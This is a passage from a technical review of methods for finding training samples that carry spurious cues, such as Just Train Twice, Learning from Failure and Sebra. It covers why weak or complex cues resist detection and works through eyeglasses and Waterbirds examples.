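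The experiment's design closely fits the sample-level account. The two answers in each added pair have the same content, so the core feature doesn't indicate which is better. Every added pair is therefore a hard carrier, and the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5 until it learns the cue. In ordinary data, answers with and without lists usually differ in quality too, so the experiment probably overstates the effect such data would have.

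*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined preference data without adding a cue. The cues in this data are weak because they predict the label poorly, not because they are especially rare. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers contained technical jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Four reward models trained on the full dataset disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. Across five features, including jargon, length and vagueness, the average correlation between the feature and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

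Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained these last two figures from answers rewritten to exaggerate a single feature, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 54.4%. They also trained no reward model on data without the imbalance, and the preference for jargon may come partly from the language models underlying the reward models. Models and people disagreed least about lists, the more predictive cue at 65.5%, because people liked lists too. If jargon predicted the annotators' choices better among pairs of nearly equal quality, the sample-level account would explain why the models rely on it more than 54.4% suggests, but the comparison does not separate close pairs from easy ones.

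## How do debiasing methods find the affected samples, and what must be true for this to work?

Finding the affected samples is easy if every training sample has a group label, but these labels are expensive. For a dataset of online comments, annotators would have to record every demographic group that each comment mentions. Many debiasing methods therefore infer the groups from a model's behaviour during or after training.

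Most debiasing methods search for bias-conflicting samples rather than carriers. A model that relies on a cue tends to misclassify these samples, so its errors can be used to identify them. A second round of training then gives them more weight. In Waterbirds, finding the bias-conflicting samples is enough to sort the whole dataset, because it has no neutral samples.

### Errors of a partly trained model

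Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a very simple procedure that later methods still use as a point of comparison. They train a first model by ordinary ERM but stop after $T$ steps. The samples it misclassifies form the error set $E$. They then train a second model on all the data, counting each sample in the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

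Using a first model's errors to find the affected samples works only if that model learns the cue before it fits the samples that contradict it. A large network trained for long enough fits every sample, which leaves no errors to use. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that error-based methods therefore can't start from a finished model without access to its earlier training. Early stopping and regularisation, such as weight decay, limit how much the first model can fit. On Waterbirds, the second model did well when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when the first had trained for much less or much longer.

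Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small validation set is enough (119 labelled images gave 86.9%), but whoever labels it has to know which cue to look for.

The error set is less pure than the description suggests. For each Waterbirds group, Liu and colleagues report the enrichment, which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. The last column shows each group's share of the error set, calculated by multiplying its enrichment by its share of the training data.

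| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 3.8% | 6.97 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 22.0% | 2.40 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background agrees with their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success on Waterbirds comes from correcting the imbalance between the classes. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but, based on the figures above, only about 37% of the landbirds on water.

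On MultiNLI, the worst group was neutral sentence pairs with a negation word. It made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, so nearly all the errors came from other groups.

### A biased model and a debiased one

A year earlier, Nam and colleagues had proposed Learning from Failure, which uses continuous weights in place of a fixed error set. It trains two models side by side, a biased model $f_B$ and a debiased model $f_D$. The biased model has a special loss, generalised cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1:

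$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. At $q = 0.7$, for example, a sample with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, and a sample with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The biased model therefore learns mostly from samples it already fits well, which strengthens whatever it learned first. If it learned the cue first, it relies on it more and more as training continues.

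The debiased model uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each sample weighted by

$$W(x,y) = \frac{\log f_B(y \mid x)}{\log f_B(y \mid x) + \log f_D(y \mid x)}$$

The weight $W$ is the biased model's share of the two models' combined cross-entropy loss, where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the biased model gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and the debiased model gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7, the losses are 0.01 and 0.36, and the weight is 0.03. A sample that both models fit equally well gets a weight of 0.5.

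These weights keep changing as the two models train. Liu and colleagues argue that such interleaved updates make training unstable, and a test of their own method is consistent with this. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they recomputed the error set from the second model every 10 epochs, and 88.6% when they did so every 50 epochs.

### Clusters and contrasting pairs

According to Le and colleagues, SPARE (Yang and colleagues, 2024) groups samples by clustering the model's outputs in the early epochs, instead of using its errors. For the rest of training, it draws more samples from small clusters and fewer from large ones. If the model classifies mainly by background in those early epochs, a waterbird on land should produce an output unlike that of most other waterbirds.

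Correct-n-Contrast (2022) also starts from a first model's errors, but uses them to choose pairs of samples for contrastive learning. It then retrains the whole network, pulling the internal representations of some pairs together and pushing those of other pairs apart. If the pairs it pulls together belong to the same class but have different cues, the representation should retain less information about the cue.

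Le and colleagues' own method clusters samples by their activations in the last hidden layer of a fully trained network. In a CelebA model that predicts hair colour, the clusters largely followed gender, age and the presence of a beard, although training had never used those labels. Some information about groups can therefore survive to the end of training. But all three attributes are common in the portraits, so the example provides little evidence about rare cues.

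### When early losses separate the groups

The early-training methods rely on the cue dominating the model's behaviour at first. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for this, the inequality $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$ from the discussion of signal strength, where $\alpha$ is the share of samples whose cue agrees with the label.

Their theorem covers two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, and every sample has a cue $a = \pm 1$. The model is an extremely wide neural network whose output $h$ is the sum of a core part and a cue part, with no shared weights. In such a network, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel determines how much a training step on sample $i$ changes the output for sample $j$. Fazla and Hashemi assume that it has the form

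$$K(x_j, x_i) = \beta^c\, y_j y_i + \beta^s\, a_j a_i$$

A training step on one waterbird raises the waterbird score of other waterbirds in proportion to $\beta^c$, and that of other birds on the same background in proportion to $\beta^s$. These strengths describe how fast the network learns each feature, not just how large the feature is in the input.

Before training, the average output over random starting weights is zero. Each sample then pushes the model towards its own label with equal force. For the cue, the aligned samples push one way and the conflicting samples push the other way, which leaves a net push of $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$. Let $m_j = y_j h_j$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Its average initially changes at the rate

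$$\frac{d m_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^c}{2} + \frac{\beta^s(2\alpha-1)}{2}\, y_j a_j$$

For aligned samples, $y_j a_j$ is $+1$ and both terms are positive. For conflicting samples, $y_j a_j$ is $-1$, and the rate is negative exactly when $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at a margin of zero.

Theorem 1 follows from this. If the condition holds, there is a time $T' > 0$ such that between 0 and $T'$, all aligned samples have a positive average margin and a loss below $\log 2$, while all conflicting samples have a negative average margin and a loss above $\log 2$. With two classes, a loss above $\log 2$ means that the model gives the true label a probability below one half and so misclassifies the sample. In this idealised setting, the error set of Just Train Twice would contain exactly the conflicting samples if training stopped before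 $T'$.

The table shows how strong the cue has to be.

| Aligned share $\alpha$ | $2\alpha - 1$ | Minimum ratio $\beta^s/\beta^c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 50 |

Suppose the cue is twice as strong as the core feature, with $\beta^c = 1$ and $\beta^s = 2$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the margin initially changes at a rate of 1.4 for aligned samples and −0.4 for conflicting ones, so the aligned samples' loss falls below $\log 2$ while the conflicting samples' loss rises above it. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the condition fails and the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. Both groups' losses then fall below $\log 2$, though more slowly for the conflicting group, and the early errors no longer reveal the cue.

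In the simple model, slower progress would identify the conflicting samples, because all samples in a group are identical. But Fazla and Hashemi also analyse a version in which each sample has its own core and cue strength. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an average core strength of 1 and a cue strength of 1 for every sample, an aligned sample with a difficult core feature of strength 0.5 progresses at a rate of 0.35, while a conflicting sample with an easy core feature of strength 1.5 progresses at 0.65. Ranking these two samples by loss would put them in the wrong order.

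The theorem does not cover neutral samples, but we can extend the calculation to them by setting $a = 0$. Their margin then grows at the rate $\beta^c/2$, and the factor $2\alpha - 1$ becomes the aligned share minus the conflicting share. In the eyeglasses data with 10% of the men as carriers, this difference is 0.05. The margins of the men with glasses grow at the rate $\beta^c/2 + 0.025\,\beta^s$, and everyone else's grow at $\beta^c/2$, so the model learns the carriers only somewhat faster. The cue pushes no group's loss above $\log 2$, however strong it is, because no samples conflict with it.

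The theorem also does not cover how long the initial period lasts. It describes an average over random starting weights, so in a single run some samples may start on the wrong side of $\log 2$ by chance.

### A cue strong enough to move samples between clusters

Later work often states its assumptions openly. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) base a clustering method on what they call the strong spurious assumption, that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature. They argue that samples with the usual cue then lie near the centre of their class in the model's feature space, and samples with an unusual cue lie far from it.

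The method takes features from a model trained by ERM and computes the mean of each class. Within each class, it treats the samples nearer to another class's mean as the presumed minority and the rest as the majority. It averages the means of these two groups with equal weight to estimate where the class mean would lie if the cue were balanced. It then learns a simple rescaling of the features that moves all samples towards these balanced means, and retrains the classifier on the rescaled features.

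Li and colleagues prove that the split is correct in a two-class model where the core feature has size 1, the cue has size $B$ and agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, and all other features are noise. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's mean from the squared distance to the sample's own class mean gives

$$d(x) = -4\left(1 + B^2(2\rho-1)\,y a\right)$$

For an aligned sample this is always negative, so the sample is nearer to its own class. For a conflicting sample it is positive only if $B^2(2\rho-1) > 1$. This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition with $\beta^s = B^2$, $\beta^c = 1$ and $\alpha = \rho$. The two idealised models require the same combination of strength and frequency, although one concerns distances and the other early losses.

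Li and colleagues' procedure skips any class in which it can't find both groups. They acknowledge that their assumption may limit the method when biases are weaker.

### Separate scores for the cue and the core

Theorem 1 also implies that, when the condition holds, any difficulty score that increases with the loss will mostly reflect the cue. This includes EL2N and other such scores that researchers use to choose training data. A common-looking bird on an unusual background can then count as harder than an unusual bird on a common background. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two models in sequence and compute a separate score from each.

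The first model is meant to learn only the cue. After each epoch, every sample gets a new weight of $\exp(-\ell_i/\text{median loss})$, where $\ell_i$ is the sample's loss. A sample with almost no loss has a weight close to 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with three times the median has 0.05. As with the biased model in Learning from Failure, samples that the model learns early gain influence.

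They then freeze the first model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs. For an aligned sample, the first model already predicts the right answer, so the second has little left to learn. For a conflicting sample, the second model has to outweigh the first's wrong answer, which it can do by learning the core feature. Each sample's cue score is its average loss over the first model's training, and its core score is its average loss over the second's.

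Fazla and Hashemi cluster the samples by their cue scores and loss curves. For a small training set, they first take samples with high cue scores, which seem to lack a strong cue, and fill the remaining places from the other group. For a larger one, they choose the samples with the easiest core features from the other group. This leaves out samples that combine a simple cue with a difficult core feature, which did the most damage in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments.

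Waterbirds allows a direct check because one can separate the birds from their backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, those scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with scores from a model trained on the birds alone (1 would mean the two sets were proportional). This is good evidence that the scores can separate the two features when the cue is strong. But if the first model learns the core feature early, the reweighting will strengthen that feature instead, and the "cue score" will no longer measure the cue.

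### Ranking samples by ease of learning

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks samples by how strongly they show spurious cues. It assumes a "hardness-spuriosity symmetry", meaning that samples with fewer spurious features are harder to learn.

Sebra uses the example of a dataset in which cows usually stand on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. A model first learns to separate the animals by background. Removing the samples it has already learned makes it learn the lighting next, and only then the animals themselves. Sebra automates this sequence. In each epoch, it removes the samples whose true label the model predicts with at least a certain probability, and it gives more weight to the easier of the remaining samples. It then ranks samples by the epoch in which they were removed.

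Kappiyath and colleagues tested the rankings on UrbanCars, an image dataset with two built-in cues, the background and an accompanying object. They compared the rankings with a reference that put samples with two aligned cues first and samples with two conflicting cues last. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Kendall's tau on UrbanCars |
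|---|---|
| Order of learning in ordinary ERM training | 0.12 |
| With removal of learned samples | 0.79 |
| With removal and reweighting (Sebra) | 0.85 |

The first row also matters for the older detectors, because even in a dataset built around two cues, the order in which the network learned the samples during ordinary training was almost unrelated to how many cues agreed with the label. Kappiyath and colleagues found that the network learned the accompanying object, the harder of the two cues, at the same time as the cars, so timing did not distinguish the two.

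Removing the learned samples largely solved this problem in UrbanCars, but the assumption still doesn't allow for differences in the core feature. For example, a typical cow on sand may be easier to learn than a half-hidden cow on grass.

### Fragile predictions after training

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tests a fully trained model, so it doesn't have to choose a stopping time. The method assumes that the model classifies aligned samples by one shared rule but has to memorise the conflicting ones individually, which makes its predictions for them more fragile. The test blurs each training image and records whether the predicted class changes. This splits each class into presumed aligned and presumed conflicting samples, and a second round of training draws from all the groups equally often.

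On Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the images in each conflicting group, along with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 were conflicting. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels. The 57.3% baseline is well below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues report for ERM on the same dataset, so the gain is not comparable with theirs. The result also comes from a single training run on one dataset with one blur setting.

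The blur may have worked for a simpler reason than memorisation. It removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, so it probably damages the bird more than the background. A waterbird on land could then change class because the background is the clearest evidence left. In that case, the test would work only if the cue survives the blur better than the core feature, and a cue as small as a pair of glasses might not. Blurring only the background would help separate the two explanations. If memorised predictions are fragile in general, the conflicting images should still change class more often. If the first result came from the surviving background, the aligned images should change more often, because they would lose evidence for their label.

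## Why does detection fail when the signal is weak?

Methods that use a model's behaviour to find the affected samples give each sample a score, such as its loss early in training, and then separate high scores from low ones. This works only if the spurious cue changes the scores by more than they vary for other reasons. A weak cue changes them too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between samples.

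### A worked example with eyeglasses

Suppose again that 500 of 5,000 men and none of 5,000 women wear glasses. The numbers below are illustrative, calculated from Fazla and Hashemi's linear model of early training, extended to samples without a cue. In that model, margins initially grow at the rate $\beta^c/2$ for people without glasses and $\beta^c/2 + 0.025\,\beta^s$ for the men with glasses. If the cue is as strong as the core feature ($\beta^s = \beta^c$), a man with glasses has a margin about 5% larger than an otherwise similar man without them.

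But photographs also differ in how clearly they show the core feature. Suppose these differences give the margins a standard deviation of 25% of their average. In standard deviations, the shift due to the glasses is

$$d = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.2$$

Suppose also that the margins follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. A common measure of how well a score separates two groups is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random carrier scores higher than a random non-carrier. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The difference between two such scores has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

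$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Now suppose a detector flags the 10% of men with the largest margins, which is as many men as there are carriers. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average man without glasses, the threshold $t$ has to satisfy

$$0.9\,[1-\Phi(t)] + 0.1\,[1-\Phi(t-d)] = 0.1$$

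The solution is $t \approx 1.30$. About 9.6% of the men without glasses (433 men) and 13.5% of the men with glasses (67 men) score above it. The detector's precision, the share of flagged men who wear glasses, is therefore about 13.5%, compared with 10% for 500 men chosen at random.

The table compares this with a shift of 3 standard deviations.

| | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.98 |
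| Carriers among the 500 flagged men | 67 | 412 |
| Precision | 13.5% | 82% |
| Score at which a man is as likely as not to wear glasses | 11.1 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. A score of $x$ multiplies the odds that a man wears glasses by $e^{dx - d^2/2}$. The odds start at 1 to 9, so this factor must reach 9 to make them even. With a shift of $d = 0.2$, the score would have to be 11 standard deviations above average, which practically no sample has. Even a man 3 standard deviations above average has only a 17% chance of wearing glasses.

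For 10% of the men to stand out by 3 standard deviations, the cue would have to be 15 times as strong as the core feature. A common cue can be much weaker and still stand out. In the idealised Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, a cue only as strong as the core feature gives aligned samples 1.9 times the margin growth from the core feature alone, and conflicting samples 0.1 times. With the same 25% variation, the two groups are 7.2 standard deviations apart. The linear model is too optimistic, since real detectors do far worse on Waterbirds, but it shows how much a cue's frequency matters even when its strength stays the same.

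### The most harmful carriers are the hardest to find

The score in this example is the sum of the cue's effect and the ease of the core feature. A detector that looks for large margins therefore tends to find the samples with the cue whose core features are easy, and Mulchandani and Kim's experiments suggest that these samples do little harm.

Without the cue's effect, a man with glasses who is just inside the hardest tenth by core feature would score −1.28. A weak cue that adds 0.2 raises his score to −1.08, which is still lower than the scores of 86% of the men without glasses, so he looks like any other man who is hard to classify. A strong cue that adds 3 would raise his score to 1.72, above 96% of the men without glasses, so even the hard carriers would stand out.

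Looking for large losses instead would not help. Glasses make a man easier to fit, so the samples with the largest losses would include slightly fewer samples that carry the signal than a random selection would.

### A difference between groups does not identify their members

Anyone who already knew which men wore glasses could easily confirm the shift. The difference between the two group averages, divided by its standard error, is

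$$z = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{4500}}} \approx 4.2$$

A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 40,000 comparisons. The scores contain information about glasses, but it becomes clear only when we average over hundreds of men.

A larger dataset would not solve the problem. With ten times as many men, $z$ would rise to about 13, but the detector's precision would stay at 13.5%. Training the model several times and averaging each man's scores would remove random variation between runs, but it would not help with photographs that show the core feature poorly, because they are the same in every run.

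Statisticians have studied the same problem in fields such as genetics and astronomy. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) distinguishes detecting whether any signal is present from identifying where it is, and describes identification as much more difficult. When debiasing researchers talk about detecting the samples that carry a spurious signal, they mean identification in this sense.

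The usual statistical model has the same form as the eyeglasses example. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), most scores follow a standard normal distribution, and a small fraction $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution with a higher mean. The paper treats shifts of 2 or 3 standard deviations as weak, but these are at least ten times the shift in the eyeglasses example.

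*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) maps what can be concluded about a signal at each combination of rarity and strength. For some combinations, a test can establish that some scores have shifted, but any list of the shifted scores will contain about as many errors as there are shifted scores. Most of them become recoverable only when the shift exceeds roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of scores that have shifted. If 10% of samples carry the signal, this is about 2.1 standard deviations.

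These results hold in the limit of very many scores and assume that the distribution without the signal is known. With 5,000 men, it would be hard to tell without labels whether the cue is present at all. The 500 carriers raise the average score of the class by only 0.02 standard deviations, about 1.4 standard errors, and for a real dataset nobody knows exactly what the average would have been without the cue.

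Training can still learn the cue because gradient descent adds up the contributions of all 500 samples that carry it, even if no one has labeled them. A detector that scores samples one at a time does not combine these contributions.

### Where the carriers fall when samples are sorted by difficulty

Mulchandani and Kim sorted training samples by difficulty to test whether carriers stand out. In CIFAR-10, they drew a line on randomly chosen images of one class, so the carriers had the same mix of easy and hard core features as the rest of the class. Any difference in difficulty should therefore come from the line.

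| Strength of the line | Position of the carriers | Spurious misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much stronger than the core feature | Almost all in the easier half | 58.0% |
| Marginally stronger than the core feature | Evenly spread | 13.76% |

With the weaker line, the difference in difficulty disappeared, but the misclassification rate only fell to 13.76%, about a quarter of its former level. Some of these errors may be ordinary confusion between the two classes, but how many is unclear because Mulchandani and Kim do not report the rate for a network trained without the line. Still, 13.76% would be a high rate for ordinary errors into a single one of the nine wrong classes.

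They describe the carriers in a bar chart as "evenly spread" but report no statistical test. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations toward the easier end would put about 57% of the carriers in the easier half of their class, with 31% in the easiest quarter and 20% in the hardest. A shift this small may not be visible in the chart. It would matter when comparing known groups, but it would not be enough to identify individual carriers.

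The men with glasses were also evenly spread. Mulchandani and Kim compared this with another CelebA task, in which the class is hair colour and the cue is gender. Early in training on that task, a strongly regularised network classified samples with the cue correctly and misclassified those without it. The same approach did not identify the men with glasses, even when half of the men wore them.

The linear model predicts a different result for this last case. If half of the men wear glasses and the cue is as strong as the core feature, the shift is one standard deviation. About 69% of the carriers would then be in the easier half of the class, which should be visible in a chart. The network may learn glasses more slowly than the core feature, which could explain why the prediction and the result differ. If the cue were one fifth as strong, the shift would fall back to 0.2 standard deviations.

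Timing is another possible explanation. Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty in the eyeglasses data after 10 of 25 epochs, starting from a network already trained on other photographs, so the linear model of the first training steps may no longer have applied. They scored Waterbirds after a single epoch, so the two datasets differ in timing as well as in the cue. Scoring the eyeglasses data after every epoch would show whether the samples that carry the cue stand out earlier.

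In Hard ImageNet, images with and without the cues were also spread across the range of difficulty. The ski class had only 100 training images in this experiment, so a moderate shift in difficulty could easily have gone undetected.

By contrast, in the standard version of MultiNLI, where many contradictions contain negation words, almost half of the samples with this cue were in the easiest quarter and 15% were in the hardest. An even spread would put 25% in each. Mulchandani and Kim therefore count MultiNLI as identifiable.

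But this is still a weak basis for picking out individual samples. The easiest quarter contains negation words about twice as often as the dataset as a whole, and one carrier in seven is in the hardest quarter. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would correspond to a shift of only about half a standard deviation. This fits the earlier result for Just Train Twice, whose error set on MultiNLI came almost entirely from outside the worst group. Identifiability is a matter of degree, and the label "identifiable" does not mean that a detector can reliably tell which samples carry the cue.

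### When the cue is as complex as the core feature

A cue can be common and still be hard to detect if the network learns it no faster than the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this using artificial data in which they could control the complexity of both features. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, which always equals the label. Another set determines the cue, which equals the label with probability $\lambda$. The remaining positions are noise.

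They used two families of functions for the features. A parity function multiplies all $d$ of its positions:

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$$

Changing any one position reverses the result, so a network that knows only some of the positions can do no better than guess. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length and takes the sign of the sum (counting zero as positive):

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\,(x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d)$$

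For the input (+1, +1, −1), the parity is −1, but the staircase function gives +1 because the staircase sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With three positions, $x_1$ alone predicts the staircase function correctly for 75% of inputs, but the parity for only 50%. A network can therefore learn a staircase one step at a time. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more representative of real data because the learning curves for staircases look more like those for real data.

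For parities, they calculated how strongly the first training step favours each feature. They compared the gradient on a position that belongs to a feature with the gradient on a noise position. For a cue of degree $s$ (the number of positions it uses) and a core feature of degree $c$, these gaps have the sizes

$$\text{cue: } \left(\lambda - \tfrac12\right)\lvert\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\rvert \qquad\qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\,\lvert\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\rvert$$

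The $\xi_k$ are Fourier coefficients of the majority function and shrink quickly as $k$ grows, so a simpler cue has a larger gap. Dividing the cue's gap by the core feature's gap gives a factor of $2\lambda - 1$, the same factor by which Fazla and Hashemi's condition reduces the cue's strength.

The table applies these formulas to inputs with 21 positions and a core feature of degree 10. In the second column, the cue agrees with the label for 90% of samples. In the third, it agrees for 55%, as in the eyeglasses data if a face without glasses counts as a cue for women.

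| Degree of the cue | Cue's gap relative to the core's, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Same ratio, $\lambda = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the model starts learning a cue of degree 4 well before the core feature, and a cue of degree 8 only slightly before it. If the cue is as complex as the core feature, the model starts learning the core feature first.

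Detection is easy when the network learns the cue well before the core feature. When it has learned only the cue, its best prediction gives the class indicated by the cue a probability of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, every aligned sample then has a probability of 0.9 for its true label and every conflicting sample has 0.1, so the network misclassifies exactly the conflicting samples.

Learning the cue also slows the learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues show that the core feature's gradient shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its normal size. At $\lambda = 0.9$, this is 36%, which gives a detector more time before the core feature catches up. At $\lambda = 0.55$, it is 99%, so there is almost no delay.

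Qiu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice and SPARE could identify the conflicting samples in parity data with a much simpler cue. They then built two harder datasets. In the first, the cue was a degree-10 staircase and the core feature a degree-14 staircase, with $\lambda = 0.9$. In the second, each input combined a photograph of a cat or dog with one of a truck or car. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and the type of vehicle was the cue, with $\lambda = 0.95$.

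They measured detection by the Jaccard score, where $A$ is the set of samples a method flags and $B$ is the set of conflicting samples:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no samples. On both harder datasets, the highest score stayed below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues repeated the detection after every training epoch, so stopping at the wrong time does not fully explain the low scores.

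If a method flags as many samples as there are conflicting ones, a Jaccard score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the flagged samples actually conflict. The two shifts in the eyeglasses example would give scores of 0.07 and 0.70. A method that scores below 0.5 is not accurate, but it may still detect some of the conflicting samples. Qiu and colleagues found that conflicting samples tended to have higher losses than others.

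In the harder staircase dataset, the first position of the cue and the first position of the core feature each correlate at roughly 0.2 with the label, so training pushes the network to learn both from the start. Until it has learned the whole core feature, it misclassifies many aligned samples too, so its errors don't cleanly separate them from samples where the cue conflicts with the label.

Suppose that at some point the network misclassifies 60% of the conflicting samples and 20% of the aligned ones. If conflicting samples make up 10% of the data, they contribute 6 errors per 100 samples, and aligned samples contribute 18. Three quarters of the errors then come from aligned samples, and the Jaccard score is 0.21, even though conflicting samples are three times as likely to be misclassified.

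Early in training, a model can learn the spurious cue and the core feature at the same time, even when the cue is simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a linear cue and a quadratic core feature. It concludes that the first model in Just Train Twice needs a minimum amount of training, because otherwise its errors may correlate poorly with the minority group.

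Kumar's perturbation test uses a fully trained model, so it doesn't depend on a separation early in training. But it looks for conflicting samples that the model had to memorise, and the eyeglasses data contain none.

The cues in the harder datasets agree with the label for 90% or 95% of samples. Qiu and colleagues' results on these datasets show that frequency alone does not make a cue detectable. They also report poor detection on real datasets, where they could not control complexity. They caution that real labels can be ambiguous and that a negation word is often part of a sentence's meaning, so the cue and the core feature are harder to separate.

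### How well difficulty scores find conflicting samples

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five scores that researchers use to choose smaller training sets. They ranked the samples by each score and used average precision to measure how close to the top the bias-conflicting samples came. Average precision is the average of the precision at successive points down the ranking. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the share of conflicting samples in the data.

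One of the five is the forgetting score, the number of times a network learns a sample and later misclassifies it. The table shows its results on Waterbirds, on a version of UrbanCars where only the accompanying object is a cue, and on MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The last column gives the improvement over a random ranking as a share of the largest possible improvement.

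| Dataset | Random ranking | Forgetting score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 23.9% | 20% |
| UrbanCars, object cue | 5.0% | 13.8% | 9% |
| MetaShift | 30.4% | 35.9% | 8% |

The cue agrees with the label for about 95% of the samples in both Waterbirds and UrbanCars, so its reliability can't explain why the score worked better on Waterbirds. A more likely reason is that the Waterbirds background is easier to learn than the UrbanCars object. Kappiyath and colleagues found that a network learned that object no earlier than the cars themselves. The correlation is weaker in MetaShift, where the cue agrees with the label for about 70% of the samples.

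Scores that measure a sample's distance from other samples in a pretrained network's feature space did even worse. Ranking samples by their distance to the centre of their class gave an average precision of 5.2% on UrbanCars, almost the same as a random ranking. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it gave 37.3%, slightly below the 38.2% of a random ranking.

But the EL2N score and a score based on the model's uncertainty were substantially better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison, including MetaShift. So a weaker correlation does not make every score fail. All five datasets contain conflicting samples to find, unlike the eyeglasses data, where a detector would have to find aligned samples among neutral ones. The comparison did not test that task.

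Even when a score is useful, most of the samples it selects can be the wrong ones. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the 10% of UrbanCars images with the highest EL2N scores and measured the correlation that remained. Their figures imply that roughly a quarter of the selected images were conflicting, compared with 5% of the full dataset. The rest still had the usual object for their class.

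## Is detection impossible in principle, and what extra information would allow it?

Mulchandani and Kim describe detecting samples that carry a weak spurious signal as "impossible/difficult" in one passage and as "impossible" in others. "Impossible" could mean that the detectors tried so far have failed, that every detector based on a model's training behaviour must fail, or that no method could find these samples.

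Mulchandani and Kim's experiments with early predictions and difficulty scores support only the claim that the detectors they tried fail. Ranking samples one at a time does badly because the scores overlap. A detector could also use the effects that samples have on one another, but Mulchandani and Kim did not try this.

People can see eyeglasses, and CelebA labels them, so the claim that nothing could find the carriers is false in this case. Mulchandani and Kim had to know who wore glasses to build a training set with no women in glasses.

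Whether every detector based on training behaviour must fail is harder to answer. Several formal results seem relevant, but they address somewhat different problems.

### Telling the cue from the core feature

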